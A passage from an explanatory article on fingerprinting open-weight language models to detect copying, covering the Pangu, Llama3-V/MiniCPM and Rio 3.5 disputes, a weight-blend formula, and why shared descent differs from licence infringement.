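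The dispute ended without an agreed answer. Both models' weights are public, so a tester could still use Zhu and colleagues' second test, which works on models with different architectures, to look for matching hidden units. If Huawei's engineers had made Pangu's experts from parts of Qwen's feed-forward layers, many of the units should match. Huawei could also release early checkpoints for others to examine.

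### Llama3-V and MiniCPM

In an earlier case, the accusers had more distinctive evidence than a similarity score. In May 2024, three developers, two of them students at Stanford, released Llama3-V, a model that answers questions about images. They said they had trained it for under $500. Users soon noticed how much it resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, which the Chinese company ModelBest and researchers at Tsinghua University had released shortly before.

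Llama3-V's code was nearly the same as MiniCPM's apart from renamed variables, and its weights ran in MiniCPM's code after a user changed the names to match. Llama3-V also behaved much like a copy of MiniCPM with a little random noise added to the weights. Llama3-V's developers first replied that they had used only MiniCPM's tokenizer.

That explanation could not account for the result of ModelBest's next test. Its researchers had trained MiniCPM to read ancient Chinese characters from a collection of bamboo strips at Tsinghua, using unpublished images they had scanned and labelled themselves. Llama3-V could also read the characters, and it made many of the same mistakes.

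The ability to read the strips worked like a targeted fingerprint, although ModelBest had not planted it for that purpose. An independent developer would have had no access to the training images, so there was little need to measure how often unrelated models could read the strips. Distillation was also unlikely, because a student model trained on MiniCPM's answers about ordinary photographs would hardly have learned a script absent from those photographs. The shared mistakes strengthened the case, since two models that had each learned the script properly would agree mainly on the correct readings.

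Two of the three developers apologised in early June and withdrew the model. They said that the third had written the code and that they had not checked its originality carefully enough.

### Rio 3.5 and a blend of two models

A dispute from June 2026 produced the clearest evidence from weights. The city government of Rio de Janeiro released Rio 3.5 Open, a 397-billion-weight model, and credited Alibaba's Qwen3.5 as its base. The Chinese laboratory Nex-AGI then claimed that most of the model was Nex-AGI's work. *Rio de Janeiro's "homegrown" LLM appears to be a merge* (Nex-AGI, 2026) reports that every weight matrix, in all 60 layers, was about 60% Nex-AGI's Nex-N2-Pro and 40% Qwen3.5.

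An ordinary similarity score would have been misleading here, because Nex-N2-Pro is itself a fine-tuned Qwen3.5. Any two models fine-tuned from Qwen3.5 are likely to have very similar weights, whether or not one developer copied the other. A tester therefore has to subtract the shared ancestor first, much as Sionic AI had to subtract the means. If R, N and Q are the weights of Rio, Nex and Qwen, the tester can estimate Nex's share as

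α = (R − Q)·(N − Q) / ‖N − Q‖²

Suppose two weights are (0.10, 0.30) in Qwen, (0.20, 0.25) in Nex and (0.16, 0.27) in Rio. Rio's change from Qwen is (0.06, −0.03) and Nex's is (0.10, −0.05), so α, Nex's share of the blend, is 0.0075 / 0.0125 = 0.6, and the blend reproduces Rio exactly. A separate fine-tune that changed Qwen by (0.02, 0.04) would have an α of 0. In a model with billions of weights, independent training is extremely unlikely to produce the same share in every matrix, and Nex-AGI says blending can't explain other fine-tuned models.

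Nex-AGI also tested the model without the system prompt that named it Rio. The model called itself Nex 79% of the time and never Rio. This alone would be weak evidence, since Phi-3-mini has called itself GPT-4 without having any of GPT-4's weights. Training on Nex's answers could explain the name but not the constant 60/40 mix.

The formula doesn't show who copied whom. If Rio is 0.6 × Nex + 0.4 × Qwen, then Nex is also (Rio − 0.4 × Qwen) / 0.6, so the same weights would also be consistent with Nex-AGI having started from Rio. As with Miqu, establishing the direction of copying requires the models' histories.

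On the model's official page, *Rio-3.5-Open-397B*, Prefeitura do Rio now confirms the merge and apologises. The city says that it uploaded the wrong file, and that the intended version had also learned from a stronger model. That could explain why Nex-AGI found no sign of further training, but not why the page originally left out Nex. AkitaOnRails' *The Rio 3.5 LLM Controversy. Plagiarism?* (2026) notes that the page had credited Qwen almost from the beginning, so the real complaint was the missing credit to Nex. Gonçalves (2026), in *Prefeitura do Rio é acusada de cópia ao lançar modelo de IA*, also reports that the city admitted an error.

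### Why some accusations held up

Ko could have avoided the false accusation by comparing GLM with one unrelated model. The controls in the Pangu case were better, but they apparently left out the most important pairs, such as Baichuan2 and Qwen1.5. A control model is useful only if it could plausibly score as high as the suspect. This is also why random controls performed badly for Nikolić and colleagues.

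Several pieces of evidence are worth more than one only if they don't share an innocent explanation. Suppose one in ten unrelated models would pass a first check and one in ten would pass a second. If the results are independent, one in a hundred would pass both. If both results depend on the models having the same design, the figure could still be close to one in ten. Most of the resemblances between Solar Open and GLM depended on design in this way, because a developer who follows a published design will end up with similar code and layer settings. Shared code could not, however, explain Llama3-V's ability to read the bamboo strips.

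Open weights also let people find mistakes quickly. Ko's claim lasted three days, partly because others could repeat the calculation. Digital Today reports that one of those who publicly disagreed was Kevin Ko, a machine learning researcher at the Korean company Kakao. The bamboo test was harder to repeat because only ModelBest and its partners had the labelled images, but anyone could run both models on the examples they had shown.

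### Descent is not infringement

Even a conclusive match would not have shown that any of these developers had broken the law. Qwen2.5-14B is available under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone modify the model and sell the result, provided they include the licence and keep the required notices. Huawei could legally have built its model from Qwen, but then its claim to have trained the model itself would have been false.

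In Rio's case too, a comparison of weights can't show whether the first release broke a licence. That depends on which notices Nex-AGI and Alibaba required and which ones came with the files. A developer known as tarruda published a compressed copy of the model, *Rio 3.5 Open 397B GGUF*, under Apache 2.0 and credited both Nex-AGI and Qwen. The city could have done roughly the same from the start.

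Upstage had promised more than any licence required. KoreaTechDesk reports that Korea's science ministry judged originality by whether a team had started from random weights and could trace the whole training process. Reusing GLM's weights would have broken that rule even with Zhipu's permission. A model could also meet the rule and still infringe copyright through its code or training data.

No court appears to have weighed fingerprint evidence in a ruling on any of these four disputes. The Korean ministry came closest to an official decision. It announced an additional check of Solar Open before the first evaluation, but it was running a competition for government support, not deciding a legal claim. In the same evaluation, it eliminated Naver Cloud, whose model processed images with a component that Alibaba had already trained for Qwen. Naver had acknowledged using the component, so the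 ministry had to decide only whether the rules allowed it, not how much similarity proves copying.
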